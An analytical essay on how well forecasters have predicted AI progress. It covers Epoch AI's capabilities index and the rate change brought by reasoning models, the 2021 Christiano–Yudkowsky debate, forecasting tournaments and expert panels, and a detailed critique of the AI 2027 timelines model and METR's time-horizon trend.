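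How much this should have changed a reader's mind at the end of 2025 depends on their prior. If AI Impacts' trends covered an average of 200 years each, which is a guess, the chance of a sharp change of rate in any given four-year window was about 1%. A ratio of 5.7 raises that to only 5%. Someone who knew that AI companies had started training models in a new way might reasonably have started at 10%, and would have ended at 39%. The fit was a good reason to watch the index closely, but too weak on its own to convince a sceptic.

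### A jump and a faster rate

A kinked line can't represent a jump, because its two halves have to meet. This may explain why the estimated break falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the index jumped that September, the line could only fit the jump by getting steeper beforehand.

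Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four metrics. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the following six months, and then repeated this with later dates. Checking predictions against later data also guards against too many parameters, since a curve fitted to noise usually predicts badly.

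On three of the metrics, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the break seems to have been both a jump and a change of rate, as with superconductors. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on some of the metrics, and the researchers say they cannot estimate the growth rate precisely.

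The fourth metric, built from a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The three metrics that accelerated mostly measure mathematics and programming. Companies can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them. Progress in law or management might not have sped up as much.

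The jump was tiny by AI Impacts' standards. On release, o1-mini scored 136.6 and beat the previous record by 6.6 points, which was less than a year's extra progress at the old rate. The lasting effect came from the change of rate. Epoch AI now estimates that the record grows by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. A search for jumps of ten years or more would have missed this change.

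### Scores since the fit

Scores published since December 2025 are a better test because nobody could have used them to choose the break. The table extends both rates from that month's record, GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1. Claude Fable 5's score comes from the same source table as GPT-5.2 Pro's, and GPT-6 Astra's comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that model.

| Date | At the old rate (8.3 a year) | At the new rate (15.5 a year) | Actual record |
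|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 159.2 | 162.7 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 3 September 2026 | 161.1 | 166.3 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Both scores are close to what the new rate predicts. Epoch AI's intervals imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for the gain from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5, so the June score is only 2.7 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one. If Astra's September score is about as precise, it is roughly 20 times as likely under the new rate. This ratio replaces the June one, because both scores measure growth from the same starting point. It counts equally against an unchanged trend and against a jump followed by the old rate, because both predict 8.3 points a year from December 2025.

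A reader who started at 10% and reached 39% after the original fit should now be about 93% confident in a change of rate, and one who started at 1% should be a little over 50% confident. A few more records will settle the question even for the second reader. The new rate implied a record of about 169.5 by 17 November 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The old rate implied 163, which GPT-6 Astra had already passed in September.

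The record shows little sign of a second acceleration so far. It rose at 12.6 points a year between December 2024 and December 2025, and at about 16 points a year over the next nine months. That difference could easily be noise, because a standard error of 2.3 points over nine months amounts to about 3 points a year.

Some of the change of rate could come from how the index is built, and more records won't remove that doubt. The size of a point depends on the curves Epoch AI assumes and on which benchmarks people write, and researchers tend to write new benchmarks around what the latest models can almost do. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, also started growing faster in 2024, but it relies on similar tasks and could have the same fault.

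### The 2021 debate on smooth and abrupt progress

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in late 2021 whether AI would transform the world smoothly or abruptly. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to warn about advanced AI. Both men expected enormous change but disagreed about how much of it people would see coming.

Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that competing companies soon make any large improvement that is cheap to make, so before anyone builds an AI system that can do something very valuable, someone will have built a slightly worse one and made money from it.

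Yudkowsky thought AI might have only a modest effect on the economy until it was already extremely dangerous. He pointed to evolution, which produced human abilities quite suddenly from brains not very different from a chimpanzee's. He also doubted that one can learn much about what matters from smooth curves, because a language model can steadily get better at predicting text while nobody knows at what point it will learn to write working programs. He complained that people who believe in smooth progress can nearly always find, after the event, some measure on which it looks smooth.

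AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews several of the same arguments and mostly agrees with Christiano. It argues that humans' sudden evolutionary success doesn't show that steady work towards scientific or engineering ability would produce a jump, because natural selection wasn't aiming at those abilities. Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, which someone could discover in a single step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. The page also considers the worry that a company could copy its first human-level system thousands of times overnight. But companies can copy any software, and the copies normally replace something only slightly worse.

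These replies are persuasive reasons not to expect a jump on any particular metric. They answer Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight less well, because AI Impacts also has to choose which metrics count. They also rely on the base rate for jumps, so they would offer little reassurance if progress became dangerous through a series of changes in its rate.

### What the Olympiad bet was worth

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected much the same from the next few years. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would be capable of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

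In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 in his favour, and a reader who had been undecided between the two should have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky's view. Because he said "at least" 16%, the ratio could be higher. If his probability had been 30%, for example, it would have been nearly 4 to 1.

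If no system had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 in Christiano's favour, or 1.1 to 1, and the same reader would have moved from 50% to 52% confidence in Christiano's view. An undecided reader would need to see Yudkowsky win five bets like this one, on unrelated questions, to become 97% confident in his view. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and anyone who had given it a 50% chance would have beaten Yudkowsky by a ratio of about 3 to 1 and Christiano by about 6 to 1.

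Even the ratio of 2 to 1 overstates how well the bet tested the two worldviews, because neither man's number follows from a belief in smooth or abrupt progress. Someone who expects smooth progress could have looked at how fast AI was improving at mathematics and said 20%. The result showed that AI progress in mathematics was faster than both men had expected, but not whether it was smooth.

The previous year's result bears more directly on that question. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on that year's problems, one point short of gold. If Christiano's view is right, we would expect a near miss like this a year before the success. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a near miss beforehand was 70% under smooth progress and 35% under abrupt progress, this one would favour Christiano's view by 2 to 1 and cancel the evidence from the bet.

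## How forecasting panels have done on AI progress

The Olympiad bet compared only two people's forecasts, but researchers have now scored AI forecasts from several hundred people. AI systems improved faster than most of these forecasters expected, especially in mathematics and programming. But the errors varied a lot between groups and questions, and the forecasts people worry about most are for dates decades away.

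### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters and experts discussed the questions in separate groups. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and members of the combined groups debated the questions and revised their forecasts. Explanations that helped other people forecast well could win prizes. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

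Participants could not wait until 2100 to collect a prize, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The forecasts for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the forecasts for AI come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

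| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect the outcome to embarrass them soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Some participants blamed the lack of movement on the format, because they had to argue in written comments with teammates they knew only by username.

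The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. A reader of the institute's announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than who answers it. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for a percentage. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities, but had no data on this.

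Years without a catastrophe will do little to show which group is right. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.73%, and the other group's was 5%. If none happens by then, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be only 1.04 to 1. If none happens by the end of the century, it will be 1.11 to 1. This is why the tournament also included short-term questions.

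### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about how AI systems would do on well-known tests. Three covered scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

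| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on all four questions, but they were surprised too. Their 8.6% for Olympiad gold was close to Christiano's 8%.

Language models improved faster than expected, and that one surprise could explain all four results. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which may overstate the evidence. If the four results together provide only as much evidence as one typical question, the ratio is about 3 to 1, and if they provide as much as two, it is 8 to 1. Either ratio is good evidence that the experts were better at forecasting AI test results in 2022, but far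 weaker evidence than four independent wins would be.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, partly because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. So the experts may have done well on AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly.

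Two simple rules, always forecasting no change and extending the current trend, did better than the typical participant. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not beat extending the trend.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

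The website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses, most of them from people who had seen the survey on X or in a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

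The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected. A value above 1 means the median respondent expected too little change.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
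| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The respondents forecast benchmarks well but did much worse on revenue, because many assumed that it would double or triple in a year, as it had before, and it grew almost fivefold. They also greatly overestimated public concern.

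OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas. The survey included questions on whether those ratings would rise, three of which could be scored. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the results are no evidence that people who forecast benchmarks well can also forecast risks.

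Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected them later. The second group scored 0.07 higher on average, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

The two groups made different forecasts, and those with early dates tended to expect higher scores. But people can also disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take much longer than many of his colleagues expect, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. If he is right, a year of high scores should not make him expect automation sooner.

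Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Averaged over the seven questions in the table, 77% of the ranges contained it, so these respondents were much less overconfident than Carlini's. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

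### The expert panel and its 2050 median

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey of a larger and less self-selected group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from April and May 2026.

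In that survey, AGI meant an AI system on general sale that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

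The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 50/80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. The overall median is therefore about 2057. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers and may not match any one person's views.

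The resolution criteria are a second problem, because panelists had to forecast what other panelists would say, and a majority could keep denying that AGI exists long after a system met the definition. The institute's own footnote describes the milestone as beating top human performance on most non-physical tasks, a much higher standard than beating 90% of professionals. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal criticised an earlier question that also depended on the panel's opinion. A forecaster who expects 30% of panelists to agree with a statement doesn't necessarily think it has a 30% chance of being true.

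The panel's benchmark forecasts have been too low so far. One question was about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

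The experts' answers about the time horizon are also hard to reconcile. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert expected 8 hours only by 2030. For that to happen, the doubling time would have to rise, from 2027, to more than three years. The superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, which implies a smaller slowdown.

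In late 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader noted that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, two more than earlier models had solved between them.

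Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that forecast implies about a 7% chance by September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof, and doing so could take years.

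### Why Metaculus dates moved later

Forecasters do not always predict earlier dates when AI improves. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the median dates for some AGI questions moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, while AI systems' measured capabilities rose. This can be rational, because a median can move later simply when time passes without the event.

A year without AGI pushes a forecaster's median date later unless benchmark results beat the forecaster's expectations by enough to offset the delay. Suppose someone in mid-2025 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving within one year and a 50% chance by mid-2028. A year without AGI would, by itself, lower the chance of it arriving by mid-2028 to 37.5%. To bring the median back to that date, the year's benchmark results would have to be 5/3 times as likely if AGI arrives by mid-2028 as if it doesn't.

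The medians can also move because different people take part or because a question requires a particular feat that companies aren't working on, so they are poor evidence about whether AI progress has slowed. An analysis that Open Philanthropy published found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks in an earlier tournament with cash prizes.

### Todd's comparison of October 2026

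In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared how the main groups of forecasters had done after 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

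Todd included his own forecasts, some of which he had made as a member of the expert panel. In August 2025 he expected AI systems to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. The median respondent to a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers did not expect AI to do this until about 2054.

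The superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion in July. But Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment, and so far it hasn't.

His ranking is useful but rough. He chose which forecasts to revisit after he knew many of the results, and several of the questions measure the same rapid progress in mathematics and programming. The company leaders' forecasts were mostly public remarks, which are harder to score than survey answers. When something forecast to take six months takes 18, the delay is only a year because the original forecast was short. The same threefold error would turn a five-year forecast into 15 years.

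In the panel's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected both AGI and the 8-hour time horizon earlier than the experts did, so superforecasters are not always the most cautious group.

### How large a correction the errors justify

Most of these groups underestimated AI, so a reader might want to adjust their next forecasts upwards, but there is little data for choosing the size of the adjustment. The AI Digest survey, for example, covered five benchmarks. The actual gain on them was on average 1.19 times the expected gain, with a standard error of about 0.16. The best estimate is therefore that respondents should have expected 19% more progress, but this is only about 1.2 standard errors from no correction. Two of the five forecasts were nearly exact, and one was too high.

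The expert panel seems to need a larger correction, since by May AI systems had nearly reached a level it had forecast for December. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) need a correction in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. So a correction has to be specific to a group of forecasters and a type of question.

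Any correction for past errors also has to allow for what forecasters have learned since. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow because he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He stopped doing this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved, so adjusting his newer forecasts upwards would correct the same mistake twice. The panel's forecasts have also risen. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

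For benchmarks, starting from the recent trend seems better than multiplying a panel's forecast by some factor. In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend beat most forecasters, and it would have corrected Todd's error directly. It would still have missed the 2025 jump in revenue.

A correction to the AGI date is harder to justify. The experts' median of 2050 is 24 years after the survey. If progress were 1.5 times as fast as they expect, the wait would be 16 years, which would move the date to 2042. This assumes they misjudge only the speed of progress. They may also misjudge how much further AI systems have to go, and high benchmark scores don't show whether their estimate of that distance is too high or too low. A reader who gives the correction an even chance of applying might settle on the mid-2040s, which is well within the experts' range.

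### Accuracy now and risk later

The most accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not agree about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 or stronger to stand out from chance, so a strong link is unlikely, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

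The participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, tended to give lower risks. But the superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Their scores therefore don't show that they are better at estimating the likelihood of extinction.

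The tournament's short-term questions also rewarded always forecasting no change, a rule that could be disastrous for long-term questions because it would give no warning of any unprecedented event. AI forecasters may have a similar problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill fades on less familiar kinds of question.

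Forecasts of harm also depend on much more than how fast AI improves. In their written arguments, participants disagreed about whether AI systems would have a reason to kill people, whether they could reach people in remote places, and whether humans would hand over control of critical systems. Scores on the MATH benchmark are not direct evidence about any of these questions.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to forecast human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster's figure rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 AI experts answered and the original question was specifically about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up was not. But it suggests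 that the two groups disagree more about what AGI would do than about how soon it will arrive. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views to look for earlier evidence that could change their minds.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said it, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1. Either result would help us judge the two groups' forecasts of when AGI arrives, but would be very little evidence about whether people survive it.

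## The AI 2027 forecast and the trend in task length

Most panel members gave dates without publishing the calculations behind them. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its calculations in April 2025 along with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story. In it, AI systems take over programming in March 2027 and far surpass humans by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The code was public, so other people could find mistakes in it, and the group has since revised its dates several times.

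### How METR measures a time horizon

The forecast started from a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR has more than a hundred software tasks, which take people anything from a few seconds to about 30 hours. It times skilled people on the tasks, then has AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success on a task from the time a person needs for it. If t is that time, the curve is

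P(success) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. Neither figure is the time the model itself spends working, which may be only minutes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of 1, so its chance of success on a four-hour task was 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

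How fast the horizon grows depends on the period and the tasks used. The last three rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (original tasks) | about 7 months |
| 2024 to early 2025 (original tasks) | about 3.5 months |
| 2019 to 2025 (revised tasks) | about 6.5 months |
| From 2023 (revised tasks) | about 4.3 months |
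| From 2024 (revised tasks) | about 2.9 months |

Task length must double 7.4 times to grow from one hour to a working month of 167 hours. That would take four years if each doubling takes 6.5 months, and less than two years if each takes 2.9 months.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them are long enough to challenge models with horizons that long. Suppose ten tasks each take people 20 hours and β is 1. A model that solves five of them has a 50% horizon of 20 hours, one that solves eight has a horizon of 80 hours, and one that solves nine has a horizon of 180 hours. A single lucky success can therefore more than double the estimate. Shorter tasks don't help much, because the model solves nearly all of them. METR could say only that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but the model's 80% horizon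 was well within the range of the tasks.

A long horizon on METR's tasks also may not carry over to real work. The people METR timed were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal points out that horizons would be much shorter if measured against experts doing familiar work. Ramez Naam added in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can grade. He reports that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest.

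### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The milestone in the April 2025 forecast was the superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, each estimated the 80% time horizon such a system would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, while Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks.

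Both started at 15 minutes and assumed that the next doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave about 45% probability to exponential growth and about 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The rest went to slowing growth. In the superexponential case, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n − 1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The table counts from April 2025, with 2,000 working hours in a year.

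| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months (January 2029) | 29 months (September 2027) |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months (May 2031) | 37 months (May 2028) |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months (January 2029) |

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. The superexponential curve therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, as the 1960 population equation did. On that date, the exponential curve has only just reached Jurkovic's 1.5 months.

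The time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the fractional reduction per doubling, so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Changing either number moves the date a lot. The forecasters' 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, so with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite in 25 to 90 months. If the doubling time is 4.5 months but each doubling is only 5% shorter, it would also take 90 months.

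The model then shortened these waits, because AI systems can help with AI research. In Lifland's median case, this help made research on algorithms 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder. The model averaged this speedup with 1, because the supply of computing power did not speed up. Under the published formula, the averaged speedup cuts each finite wait in the table by nearly half. The earliest date moves from September 2027 to July 2026, which has already passed.

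With Lifland's values and allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, this version of the model gave a median of August 2027. The forecasters preferred another version, which required a horizon of only about half a month on tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests. It then added separate estimates of the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling larger and more complex programs and lowering the cost. At the central values, reaching that horizon took about 18 months and closing the gaps about 24, without counting any help from AI.

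This second version had a median of December 2028. Lifland's overall median was 2030 because he expected factors missing from the models to cause more delays than speed-ups. Kokotajlo's was 2028. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though both their medians were later.

### Whether longer tasks get easier to master

The superexponential curve has the largest effect on the dates, and titotal found the reasons for it weak. One reason was that AI companies now release models sooner after training them. But titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which counts against the curve, and Lifland agreed to remove this argument. Another reason was that the horizon had grown faster since 2024, but a shift to a faster exponential rate or a one-time boost from new training methods could also explain that. In their late 2025 reply, the forecasters agreed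 that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for the curve.

They relied instead on two arguments about long tasks, and said they should have given the superexponential curve a probability above 45%. The first argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from one-year to two-year tasks mostly takes planning and noticing mistakes. Those last two skills are much the same in every long project, so an AI system that acquires them should improve at all long projects together.

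The other argument is that an AI system better than people at projects of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, growth must eventually be faster than exponential.

Whether a system's 80% horizon is finite depends on how well it corrects its own mistakes. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal error on each day's worth of human work. It would succeed on a 223-day project 80% of the time (0.999^223 ≈ 0.8) and less often on longer ones, so its 80% horizon would be finite even if it far outperformed people. The forecasters acknowledged this possibility in their April 2025 text. They now think that a system much better than people would probably catch nearly all its errors, but they do not rule out a finite horizon.

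Growth may not become superexponential soon, even if it eventually must. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial between tasks of a few weeks and a few months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, they suggested that the formula speeds up too much at short horizons.

The forecast depends heavily on when the acceleration starts. If doublings take 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working week, and only then does each become 10% shorter than the last, the horizon takes 44 months instead of 29 to reach 1.5 months. This moves Jurkovic's date from September 2027 to December 2028, not counting any speed-up from AI. The general argument for superexponential growth seems plausible, but it gives little support for acceleration from the first doubling.

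Titotal also objected that the date when the model's time horizon reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user had set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on what AI systems can already do.

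That answers the objection. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so the doubling time at that point would be 4.5/0.9^36 months, or more than 16 years, and task length would take about 166 years to reach infinity. But the forecast therefore depends on measuring the present doubling time correctly.

### Mistakes in the code and the text

A model of AI progress should also give sensible results for the past. When titotal ran this one backwards, it implied that AI research in 2022 was much slower than it would have been without any help from AI, which makes no sense. The forecasters traced this to a bug in how the model made AI's help grow over time. Halfway to the superhuman coder, research on algorithms was supposed to be 1.87 times as fast as normal, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later.

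With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits METR's earlier data much better, and the exponential curve fits the oldest data worse. The forecasters admitted that the good fit was partly luck, because they had not run this test before publishing. They also gave the earliest points little weight, since METR measured the oldest models on a very different set of tasks. This is a fair reason to discount a poor fit to those points, but it also makes a good fit weaker evidence for the curve.

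The text and graphs differed from the code in several places:

- **The public graph:** A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed a curve in which each doubling was supposedly 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve did not come from the model. The forecasters later found that it didn't even follow the 15% rule, and they apologised. They noted that it showed longer horizons for 2025 than the model did, so comparing new results with it had understated the support for their forecast.
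- **The research benchmark:** The second version of the model appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. In the code, the forecasters simply entered their own dates. They replied that they had listed those dates and had used the fit as a guide, but agreed that the text was unclear. They have since dropped this step.
- **The exponential case:** Even the "exponential" curve accelerated over time, because the model added the help from AI to it. The forecasters clarified the wording.

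The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for corrections, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Addressing all the problems they had raised, along with a few smaller fixes, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. No change in the world caused this 27-month shift, so a reader who had relied on the original median was relying partly on programming errors.

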